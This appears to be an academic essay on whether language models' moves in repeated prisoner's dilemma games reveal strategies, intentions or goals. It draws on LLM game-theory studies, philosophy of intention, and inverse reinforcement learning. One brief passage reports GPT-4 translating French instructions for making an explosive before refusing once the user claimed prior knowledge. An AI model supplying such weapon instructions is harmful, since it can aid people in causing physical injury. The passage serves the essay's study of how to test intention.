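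Fontana and colleagues chose the ten-round window because of how Llama 2 behaved against a partner that always defected. With the full history in its prompt, the model took five to ten rounds to settle on defection, then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. A ten-round experiment would have missed that return. With only ten rounds of history visible, the model kept defecting.

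In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a script that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. The result held when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, or described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins.

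Both Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift prescribe these moves, although Akata and colleagues' word for the behaviour, "unforgiving", suggests Grim. Telling the two strategies apart would have required a second defection in the script.

Two further prompts revealed more than extra rounds against the same script would have. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it still defected in every round, so its defections don't require it to expect another defection. GPT-4 had kept the same strategy through every earlier change of wording, but when the researchers added one sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round 3.

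### Strategic personalities

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Felipe Affonso attributes "strategic personalities" to language models, a stronger term than "strategy". He means coherent profiles of behaviour that come from each developer's training. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Across the ten games he classes as cooperation games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

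The models faced scripted opponents such as Tit-for-Tat, Grim and AllD, which produce more varied histories than two copies of one model. Affonso then sorted the models into types by how often they cooperated after the opponent had cooperated and after it had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
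| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocal |

GPT-5 Nano's type fits its figures well, but the distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is unsound. Affonso bases it on forgiveness, which he measures as cooperation immediately after a defection. Tit-for-Tat and Grim would both score zero, because they differ only after the opponent has returned to cooperation. The labels also don't match the figures, since GPT-4.1 forgives less often than Gemini 3 Pro but is classed as a reciprocator.

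Some models faced different opponents, which makes their results harder to compare. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other as well as the scripts. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the scripts, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Claude's two cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four larger models about 70%. Part of that gap could come from the difference in opponents, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate less when it meets more defectors.

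Affonso's round-by-round figures reveal more than his types. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 and in none in round 10, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. The four strategies in the studies by Huynh and Han cannot represent Gemini's pattern because none of them takes the round number into account.

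Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though he concedes that they may not reason backwards from the last round. Either explanation would account for the same cooperation rates.

The word "personality" also implies that the behaviour would persist in other settings. Affonso planned to test this with different cover stories, goals and personas, but didn't run those conditions at scale. Changes of this kind reversed Qwen's behaviour in the study by Han and colleagues, and a change of units transformed Grok's. So far, Affonso's profiles describe only how his models play under one family of prompts.

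### Predicting play in a fixed setting

Some of this behaviour is regular enough to predict for a given model, prompt and type of opponent. When Han and colleagues repeated the games for Gemini 3.5 at four payoff scales, its cooperation rates differed from the earlier ones by 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. Anyone deploying that model in the same game with the same prompts could reasonably expect similar rates. Affonso's results also support the prediction that Gemini 3 Pro will defect in the last round of a game announced to have ten rounds.

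These predictions apply to a particular version of a model. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, though both faced the same range of opponents. A company that relied on measurements of the older model would have been badly wrong about the newer one. Affonso writes that a company making this upgrade would see 33 times as much defection, but by his own figures defection rose from about 50% to 94%, which is slightly less than double.

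Labels can also show that play has changed, even when they don't identify the strategy behind it. Han and colleagues used the same classifier at every payoff scale, so the sharp drop in Grok's AllD labels reflects a real difference in its moves. With exact matching, a record that fits none of the four strategies also shows that the model didn't follow any of them without error in that game.

Neither Huynh and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report whether their labels predict moves that the classifier hasn't seen. A researcher could test this by labelling the first six rounds of a game and using the named strategy to predict the last four, or by labelling a model's play against one partner and predicting its play against another. The label would have to do better than guessing that the model will repeat its last move, which could be hard because some of the persistence scores are so high.

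## What would make it right to say that a program intends something?

Knowing a program's whole strategy would not settle whether it intends anything, and philosophers disagree about what would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses of "intention". People can have an intention for the future, such as a plan to defect in the last round; they can do something intentionally rather than by accident; and they can act with a further intention, such as defecting in order to deter. Calling a retaliatory move an attempt at deterrence is a claim about this further intention.

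### Reasons, plans and predictions

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe says that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question applies if a player can answer "to stop her defecting again", but not if the answer is "my hand slipped". Thompson's (1998) encyclopedia entry on the book, also titled *Intention*, recounts Anscombe's example of a shopper with a list and a detective who follows, writing down what goes into the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas a shopper whose basket doesn't match the shopping list corrects the basket. A strategy classifier's label is like the detective's list, so it is wrong if it doesn't fit the moves. An intention to cooperate is like the shopping list, so if a player with that intention defects by accident, the mistake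 is in the move.

Michael Bratman, whose scheme Han and colleagues borrowed in 2011, treats intentions as parts of plans. In his view, an intention involves a commitment beyond the agent's desires and beliefs, while the approach he contrasts with his own reduces intentions to those desires and beliefs. Someone who has decided to cooperate until round 9, for example, rules out options that conflict with the plan, works out the steps it needs, and reconsiders only if something relevant changes.

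Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts instead from three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can use physics, or can rely on the system's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. The observer can also treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and argues that if it lets an observer make many reliable predictions about a system, that system really does have beliefs and desires. He applies the stance to people, chess computers and even thermostats.

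The intentional stance adds little for a program hard-coded to play Tit-for-Tat, because a table of five entries already predicts every move. Nobody can write down a comparable table for a large language model, so attributing aims to one might improve predictions.

### The right moves from the wrong process

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. He held that two systems could behave alike in every situation, actual or possible, and yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. His best-known example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. The people who compiled the conversations did all the thinking behind the machine's sensible replies.

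A lookup table for conversation would be too large to build, but one for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma needs only 1,023 entries, each either C or D, and fits in 128 bytes. The table could copy the moves of a person who retaliates to deter defection, and it would deter partners just as well, even though nothing in it represents a partner or a future.

Block's argument was about intelligence, but it also applies to intention if intending something requires thought. He doesn't require the thinking to work as it does in people. Block writes that it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but had quite different psychological mechanisms. So the differences between a language model and a brain don't by themselves rule out intentions in the model.

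### If the outcome were secured anyway

Two groups of computer scientists have given precise definitions of the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have needed to act as it did had the outcome been guaranteed without the act.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with what the agent believes, expressed as probabilities over causal models of its situation, and with the utility it assigns to each result. Let *a* be the act, *O* a set of outcome variables, REF(*a*) the alternatives worth comparing, and EU expected utility. The agent intends to affect every variable in *O* if

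EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would leave it), taken over *a′* in REF(*a*)

and no smaller part of *O* meets the same condition.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money and doesn't intend to destroy the car.

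The two definitions differ about which particular result an agent intends. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, an agent intends the best result it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video recommender whose goal is to keep people watching. Its best result is a user who falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about, yet the 2018 definition implies that it intends the user to "watch" only in that case. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends particular outcomes only in the circumstances where its act makes a difference, so the recommender intends the user to watch in those circumstances and not when the user is asleep.

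### One retaliatory defection

Suppose the partner has just defected and the player answers with a defection. The player expects the partner to cooperate this round, so it will earn 10 points by defecting or 6 by cooperating. It also believes retaliation will restore cooperation, which makes the rest of the game worth 30 points to each player. If it cooperates instead, the rest will be worth only 20 to each. The prompt contains an instruction to answer every defection with a defection.

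The table shows what each move is worth to four players with different goals. The last three columns give the value of cooperating if the partner's later cooperation, the 10 points, or both were guaranteed in advance.

| What the player values | Defect | Cooperate | Later cooperation secured | 10 points secured | Both secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, whole game | 40 | 26 | 36 | 30 | 40 |
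| Both players' points, whole game | 70 | 52 | 72 | 56 | 76 |
| Own points, this round | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Obeying the instruction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four players defect. Applying the definition means finding the smallest set of outcomes that, if secured, would make cooperating at least as good as defecting. For the player who values both players' points, securing later cooperation is enough (72 against 70), so it defects to deter. For the player who looks only at this round, securing the 10 points is enough, so it defects to earn more now.

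A player that wants points for itself over the whole game would still defect if it were guaranteed only one of the two outcomes, deterring the other player or earning more in the current round. Cooperating is as good as defecting only if both are guaranteed, so the player intends both. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a player never retaliates purely to deter, because defecting also always earns more in the current round. Only a player that loses something by defecting can retaliate purely to deter.

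Neither outcome matters to the obedient player. Its intention is harder to test because it obeys by defecting, so nobody can secure its obedience while it cooperates. The observer has to add another variable, such as the operator's approval, and ask whether the player would cooperate if the operator approved of either move. Deleting the instruction would test only whether the instruction caused the defection, which it might have done by making the partner sound hostile.

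The choice of variables in a model can change whether a person counts as intending an outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it kills a man and the collision stops it before it kills five others. The person intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but also intends the death if one variable covers both. They accept that intention is "very much model dependent".

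What an agent intends also depends on the alternatives considered. A single move has only one alternative, but a whole strategy has many. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay that would please his parents. Similarly, a Tit-for-Tat player's intentions may depend on whether the observer compares its strategy with AllC or AllD.

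### Securing outcomes in a prompt

An observer rarely knows a program's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a test that needs neither. The observer guarantees an outcome in the agent's environment and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues call the intention identified this way "behavioural intention". Their usage, unlike that of Han and colleagues, connects behaviour to an outcome, and the observer has to change the situation to detect the intention.

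Ward and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, this test agrees with their definition based on beliefs and utilities. The agent must maximise expected utility under every such change, and it must prefer its original policy to the alternative only when the original earns strictly more. The second condition deals with ties, such as 40 against 40 in the table.

They tried the test on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Given the goal of making a user say "banana", GPT-4 steered the conversation towards yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. The apple version is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 didn't stop just because the user named a fruit.

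Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the sentence changed something besides whether the user already knew how to make the explosive.

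The experiment by Akata and colleagues described earlier comes close to testing deterrence, because GPT-4 kept defecting even when told that its partner would defect only once. If it took this as a guarantee, it can't have been defecting only to secure the partner's cooperation. Of the four players in the table, this excludes only the one who cares about both players' points.

Current models probably do not meet the conditions of the theorem, since rescaling the penalties alone changed the play of all five models in the 2026 study by Han and colleagues. When a model's answers shift that easily, one changed answer after one added sentence is weak evidence of intention, so controls like the apple are essential.

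### Scoring behaviour against a stated goal

Other researchers measure how strongly behaviour points towards a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. For a single decision, the calculation has four steps:

1. State a goal as a utility function *U*.
2. Imagine a range of players who pursue it with different degrees of competence. Each chooses option *d* with probability proportional to exp(β × EU(*d*)). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the player more reliably picks the best option.
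3. Find the β that best predicts the observed choices, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gave them.
4. Subtract the result for random guessing.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction averages −0.50 and random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

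Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, with the player's own points in the current round as the goal, AllD scores 0.69 per move, and a player who defects at random 80% of the time scores 0.19. AllC also scores 0.69. The measure counts reliably doing the worst thing as equally goal-directed, though MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. AllD would score 0.69 for the goal of leaving the partner with as few points as possible, too, since defection always achieves that as well. The score therefore can't separate greed from spite. (Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the goal itself, faces a related problem.)

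The observer also has to choose which variables the goal may concern. If it may concern the player's own moves, every deterministic strategy gets the maximum score, because the player is perfectly directed at making those moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence relative to the chosen variables, and a low score may only mean that the observer left out the right one. Calculating the score also requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of play alone isn't enough.

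Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. They see no general way to distinguish between goals such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They also argue that the calculations become intractable when two agents respond to each other's decisions. This second objection has less force in the experiments discussed here, since a scripted partner can count as part of the environment and a ten-round game is small. The first objection applies fully, because the goals "more points", "more points than the partner" and "at least 50 points" may all lead to the same moves.

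### Cooperating with a copy

Changing one possible reason for a behaviour at a time can rule out some explanations of it. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026), a study of seven models and over 200,000 decisions, separated a partner's identity from whether the partner could be expected to choose the same way as the model. Models cooperated as much with a stranger who was expected to choose the same way as with a copy of themselves who was. Cooperation depended on the expected similarity of choice, and identity had no additional effect. An observer who saw only that a model cooperates more when it learns that its partner is a copy might have inferred loyalty to its own kind.

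Even a player who wants only points could have a reason to cooperate if it expects its partner to choose as it does. If the partner makes the same choice with probability *x*, cooperating earns 6*x* on average and defecting earns 2*x* + 10(1 − *x*), so cooperating does better when *x* is above 5/7 (about 71%). Philosophers dispute this reasoning. Evidential decision theory supports it because the player's own choice is evidence about the partner's, while causal decision theory recommends defection regardless because the choice doesn't affect what the partner does.

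Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70%, at a score of 80%, and fell to zero above that score. Each figure comes from only ten samples, but the differences between models are large.

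These contrasts are evidence against two simple goals. A model loyal to its own kind should treat a copy better than a similar stranger. A model that aimed for the highest total for both players should cooperate at any similarity score, because cooperating raises the total whatever the partner does. A model that aims to score points and accepts the evidential argument would fit the results from the six models, but so would one that is willing to cooperate and tries to avoid being exploited.

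### What moves could show under each account

Dennett's account gives moves the largest role, but it can still distinguish the points-seeking Grim player described at the start from the vengeful one by counting what a system does outside the game as part of its behaviour. Suppose an experimenter guarantees 10 points a round for either move, fixes the partner's later moves and adds a small bonus for cooperating. The player who wants points will now cooperate, and the vengeful player will keep defecting. An observer who takes this approach needs evidence from many different situations. The forecasting method of Za and colleagues needs only 5 to 10 scenarios to explain about half the variation in a model's other choices. That is useful, but Dennett's test also requires that the predictions work because they attribute beliefs and desires to the model.

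The blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009) points out that Anscombe was willing to attribute intentions to animals without language. On her account, then, a player's moves can be evidence of intention even without the player's answer to "Why?", if they are organised as a means to an end. For example, a player who retaliates to deter should stop once the partner is cooperating reliably, and should use a free warning message instead if one is available. A language model can also answer "Why?" in words, but whether that answer gives its real reason is a separate question.

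Commitments of the kind Bratman describes should show up across rounds, but so would habit, which could also produce persistence scores as high as Qwen's and Grok's. A defender of Bratman can reply that plans and habits produce different behaviour when a plan calls for change. For example, two players who agree to take turns defecting must switch moves every round, which a habit of repetition would prevent. A hard-coded rule could alternate too, so the experimenter would also have to give the player relevant and irrelevant news halfway through. A committed player should carry on if the points only change units, but reconsider if the partner breaks the agreement.

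Block holds that no collection of moves is enough, because a large enough table could reproduce them all. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. The 128-byte table is easy to expose, since it has no entry for an eleventh round and can't respond to new payoffs. Each new kind of test would force its designer to store more answers in advance, until a table was no longer a believable explanation. But a record of the ten-round game alone contains no such tests.

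## If the strategy were known, would it reveal the goal?

Knowing a player's complete strategy may not reveal its goal. The two Grim players described at the start followed the same strategy but wanted different things, and this can also happen with players who cooperate.

### Selfish, generous and obedient cooperators

Suppose the payoffs are the usual 10, 6, 2 and 0, and a player knows that its partner follows Tit-for-Tat. The player cooperates after every history. At least three kinds of player would do this.

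A selfish player wants only its own points. It gives each round w times the weight of the round before, because the game may end or because it is impatient. Defecting once gains it 4 points now and loses it 6 in the next round, the same trade-off Ann faced with Bob. No strategy therefore does better than steady cooperation when w is 2/3 or more. After a slip, the player goes straight back to cooperating, which loses it 2 points but restores mutual cooperation a round sooner.

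A generous player ignores the future but values each of its partner's points at a fraction *a* of its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 + 6*a* and defecting is worth 10, so the player cooperates when *a* is at least 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 10*a* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*a*, so the player cooperates when *a* is at least 1/4.

An obedient player follows an instruction to cooperate in every round and doesn't care about anybody's points.

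All three play AllC, so we could not tell them apart however long they played with this partner. Many mixed goals fit this behaviour too. A player who is both patient and generous cooperates whenever w(6 − 4a) is at least 4 − 6a. If it values the partner's points at a third of its own (a = 1/3), w needs to be only 3/7.

A single-round game distinguishes the selfish player from the generous one. With no later rounds to consider, the selfish player defects, while a generous player whose a is at least 2/3 still cooperates. The observer can then measure generosity by changing the temptation payoff. If it rises from 10 to 11, only players whose a is at least 5/6 cooperate with a cooperator.

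But cooperation in a single round doesn't prove generosity. The obedient player also cooperates if its instruction covers the new game. So does a player who expects its partner to choose as it does and accepts the evidential argument, and so does a selfish player who doesn't believe the round is the last. Defection is also ambiguous, since the player may be selfish, or it may be willing to cooperate but expect its partner to defect.

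Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, removed the uncertainty about the partner's move. Their volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma in which one person moved first and each round had a 60% chance of leading to another. Before learning whether a round was the last, the second mover stated four moves, one for each combination of the first mover's choice and whether the game would continue. Among the 30 second movers in the main treatment, the choices were:

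| Second mover's rule | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation only if the game continues | 33% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% |
| Always cooperate | under 5% |
| Other | 13% |

A player who returns cooperation only while the game continues is hardly acting out of generosity alone. Reuben and Suetens call this behaviour reputation building and attribute 57% of the second movers' cooperative moves to it. Yet it earned an average of 48.0 points, no more than the 48.1 earned by constant defection. The title of their later paper, *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (2018), suggests another explanation, that some players may cooperate because they wrongly think they will earn more by doing so.

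### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which scores each result of each action, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead recovers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem for behaviour that an observer knows to be optimal. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends the approach for studying the opaque reward functions that developers use to train language models on human feedback.

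A reward function that gives every outcome a value of 0 fits any observed behaviour, because it makes every strategy optimal. Ng and Russell avoided this answer by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives, but that preference comes from the researcher, not the data.

Potential shaping is harder to exclude. The observer gives each situation a number called its potential. The new reward for a move is the old reward, plus w times the potential of the next situation, minus the potential of the current one. Over a whole game these changes cancel, except for the potential of the starting situation.

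In the game with Tit-for-Tat, the partner is about to either cooperate or defect. Let the first situation have a potential of 8 and the second a potential of 0, with w = 3/4. Since the partner copies the player's last move, cooperating always leads to the situation with potential 8.

| Partner's move | Player's move | Points | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 6 | 6 + 6 − 8 = 4 |
| C | D | 10 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 |
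| D | C | 0 | 0 + 6 − 0 = 6 |
| D | D | 2 | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 |

Steady cooperation earns 24 in points and 16 in shaped reward, while constant defection earns 16 and 8. Every other strategy's total is also exactly 8 lower in shaped reward than in points, so both reward functions rank all strategies in the same order. But under the shaped rewards, cooperating is better in every round, whatever the partner does. In a one-round game, a player who wants points would therefore defect, while a player who wants the shaped rewards would cooperate.

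Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards an observer can't tell apart, even with unlimited data. They considered Boltzmann-rational players, who choose each move with probability proportional to exp(β × its long-run value). Such a player's complete behaviour leaves its reward ambiguous in two ways. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward among an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same.

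Suppose the partner chooses each move by tossing a coin. Cooperating then earns 6 points if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects, an average of 3. A player who valued mutual cooperation at 0 and being exploited at 6 would have the same average and make the same choices as a player who wanted points. Against a partner who always defects, however, the player who wanted points would defect and the other would cooperate.

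A player who always picks the best move reveals even less. Its choices show which move it prefers but not by how much, so any change to the rewards that keeps the same moves optimal fits its behaviour equally well. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that when a player's concern for the future doesn't fall at a constant rate, its behaviour still can't distinguish between rewards that differ by modified forms of potential shaping.

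None of this matters to an observer who only wants to predict good play in the same game, because all the remaining rewards recommend the same moves. It matters once the game changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever a new environment responds differently to an action, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives that action any average value one likes. (This result allows rewards to depend on what an action leads to as well as on the action itself.)

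### The decision procedure is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the player turns its goal into moves. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. Any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which reward function the agent has.

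The player who always cooperates with Tit-for-Tat fits all of these pairs:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | Own points |
| Cooperates whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting |
| Minimises total reward | Minus own points |

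The last player wants as few points as possible but always makes the worst choice for that goal. It therefore behaves exactly like the selfish maximiser in every game, so testing it in more games would not distinguish the two. The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues had the same sign ambiguity.

Armstrong and Mindermann then asked whether an observer could choose the simplest pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

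1. Any pair that fits is enough to compute the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. The three middle pairs in the table add only a few instructions to that program. "Give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does" is one example. They are therefore among the shortest pairs that fit.
3. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so a pair with the opposite goal is about as short as the original.

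Program length depends on the programming language, as it did with Tit-for-Tat and Grim, so the argument holds only for languages in which these operations are short. Computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible description of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. This part of the argument is weaker for simple software. If a programmer wrote a player as an explicit search for the most points, the intended pair would be about as short as the degenerate pairs. Simplicity would then favour none of them, and the reversed goal would remain a candidate.

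Few people would take seriously the idea that a player wants to lose points and fails every time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. With an AI system, the training history can support such an assumption. If developers rewarded points and kept the versions that scored well, they have good reason, beyond the system's moves, to reject the idea that it wants to lose points.

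### Assuming that the player is nearly rational

An observer can assume a particular planner, such as Boltzmann rationality. If that assumption is correct, every reward that fits the player's complete behaviour ranks strategies in the same order as the true reward, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains. This guarantee is limited to the environment that the observer studied.

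*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the observer can be wrong about β, which sets how reliably the player picks better moves, and still recover the right ranking. With any other kind of mistake about the player, the observer may recover the wrong ranking.

Language models appear to break the assumption in other ways. A Boltzmann-rational player with two options picks the better one more than half the time at any β, so rescaling the payoffs alone shouldn't turn a player that mostly defects into one that always cooperates. Grok made that switch in the 2026 study by Han and colleagues. It could still be Boltzmann-rational if its expectations about its partner changed with the units, but then the observer would have to model those expectations too.

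Another option is to learn the player's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) found that this might work if the learned planner stays close to optimal. The tests used simple simulated problems, and the method still assumes the player is nearly rational.

### Changing the game

The one-round test is a simple case of the method in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), in which the observer chooses how actions lead to new situations and watches the same agent in each environment. If the observer can choose any environment, the algorithm recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. The agent must act optimally and have the same reward throughout.

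Even then, behaviour doesn't reveal whether somebody has added a constant to every reward, and this can matter. Subtracting 7 from each payoff turns 10, 6, 2 and 0 into 3, −1, −5 and −7. The player's best strategy stays the same as long as it can't affect the length of the game. If players can quit and receive 0, one with the original payoffs has no reason to leave, but a steady cooperator with the reduced payoffs would leave at once.

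The requirement that the reward stay constant is a serious difficulty with language models, because an observer usually changes the game by changing the prompt. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, adding one sentence to the prompt changed Claude's inferred strategy. If a new prompt can change what a model aims at, results from two prompts may reflect two different goals.

A model's beliefs can also change its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of ambiguous rewards to an agent's world model, which is its beliefs about how its environment works and what its actions cause. An observer who has a good estimate of a model's reward but can't tell what the model believes about its partner may be unable to predict how it will respond to a new partner.

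### Comparing players who look different distances ahead

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why a single player's behaviour reveals so little about their goal. Behaviour depends only on the long-run value of each move, which combines the reward the move earns now with the value of the situation it leads to. Whatever long-run values an observer assigns to the situations, some reward function will account for the behaviour. The game against Tit-for-Tat has two situations, so the observer can choose two values freely.

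Observing a second player with the same reward but a different weight on the future can remove most of this freedom. Suppose one player has w = 0 and the other w = 3/4. The first player's odds of cooperating show how much more it gets from one move than from the other in the current round. The second player's odds also depend on how much better it is to meet a cooperating partner next time. By comparing the two players' odds, the observer can work out how much better that is, and from it the whole reward function apart from a constant.

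This calculation requires players to randomise in a particular way. Cao and colleagues assume that each player maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its moves, so we can infer how strongly it prefers one move from how often it chooses that move. If both players always cooperated, we could infer only that they preferred to cooperate, not how strongly.

The environment must also be suitable. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy test for this. With two moves and two discount weights, the observer takes the probabilities of each next situation after cooperating and subtracts those after defecting. Doing this for each current situation gives the rows of a matrix, whose rank must be one less than the number of situations. Against Tit-for-Tat, cooperating always leads to a cooperating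 partner and defecting to a defecting one, so both rows are (1, −1). The rank is 1 and there are two situations, so the game passes.

It fails if the reward may also depend on the round number. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of players is enough when part of the situation changes regardless of what the players do. For example, a bonus for reaching round 5 can't affect anyone's moves if everyone reaches round 5 anyway. Restricting the possible rewards can help. An observer who assumes the player cares only about its own points and the partner's has far fewer numbers to estimate, but will never discover that the player was following an instruction.

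The observer must also know the discount weights. In a toy problem with two players, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried many pairs of weights. For every pair, exactly one reward function (up to a constant) reproduced the players' behaviour, so finding a unique reward function didn't show that it was correct. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. But in the paper's other test problems, only the true weights could reproduce the behaviour.

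### Latent intentions in public goods games

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, January 2026) applies these ideas to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in earlier experiments lasting 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, people decided how much of their money to put into a shared project. The experimenters multiplied the total and divided it equally, so each contribution helped the group but cost the contributor more than it returned.

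The researchers first sorted people into six clusters for each length of game. They measured similarity with dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress parts of a record before comparing it with another. Two people who abruptly stop contributing can therefore end up in the same cluster even if one stops in round 3 and the other in round 7.

They then used a method that Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues developed partly on data from mice in a maze (*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, 2023). The method assumes that an agent has several reward functions, pursues one at a time in a Boltzmann-rational way, and switches between them with fixed probabilities. It repeatedly estimates which reward function was active at each step and adjusts the functions to fit. Zhu and colleagues say that each reward function corresponds to one intention. This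 sense of "intention" differs from "behavioural intention", which names a strategy, and does not include the commitment that Bratman requires.

With two reward functions, the model recovered familiar types, such as persistent free riders and steady contributors, and a less familiar group, the "Switchers", who made up 21.4% of participants. The model estimated that Switchers had a 39–48% chance of changing intention in each round. Their share fell from 41% in the seven-round games to 34%, 10% and 0% in the longer ones. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people explore at first and commit when they have more time.

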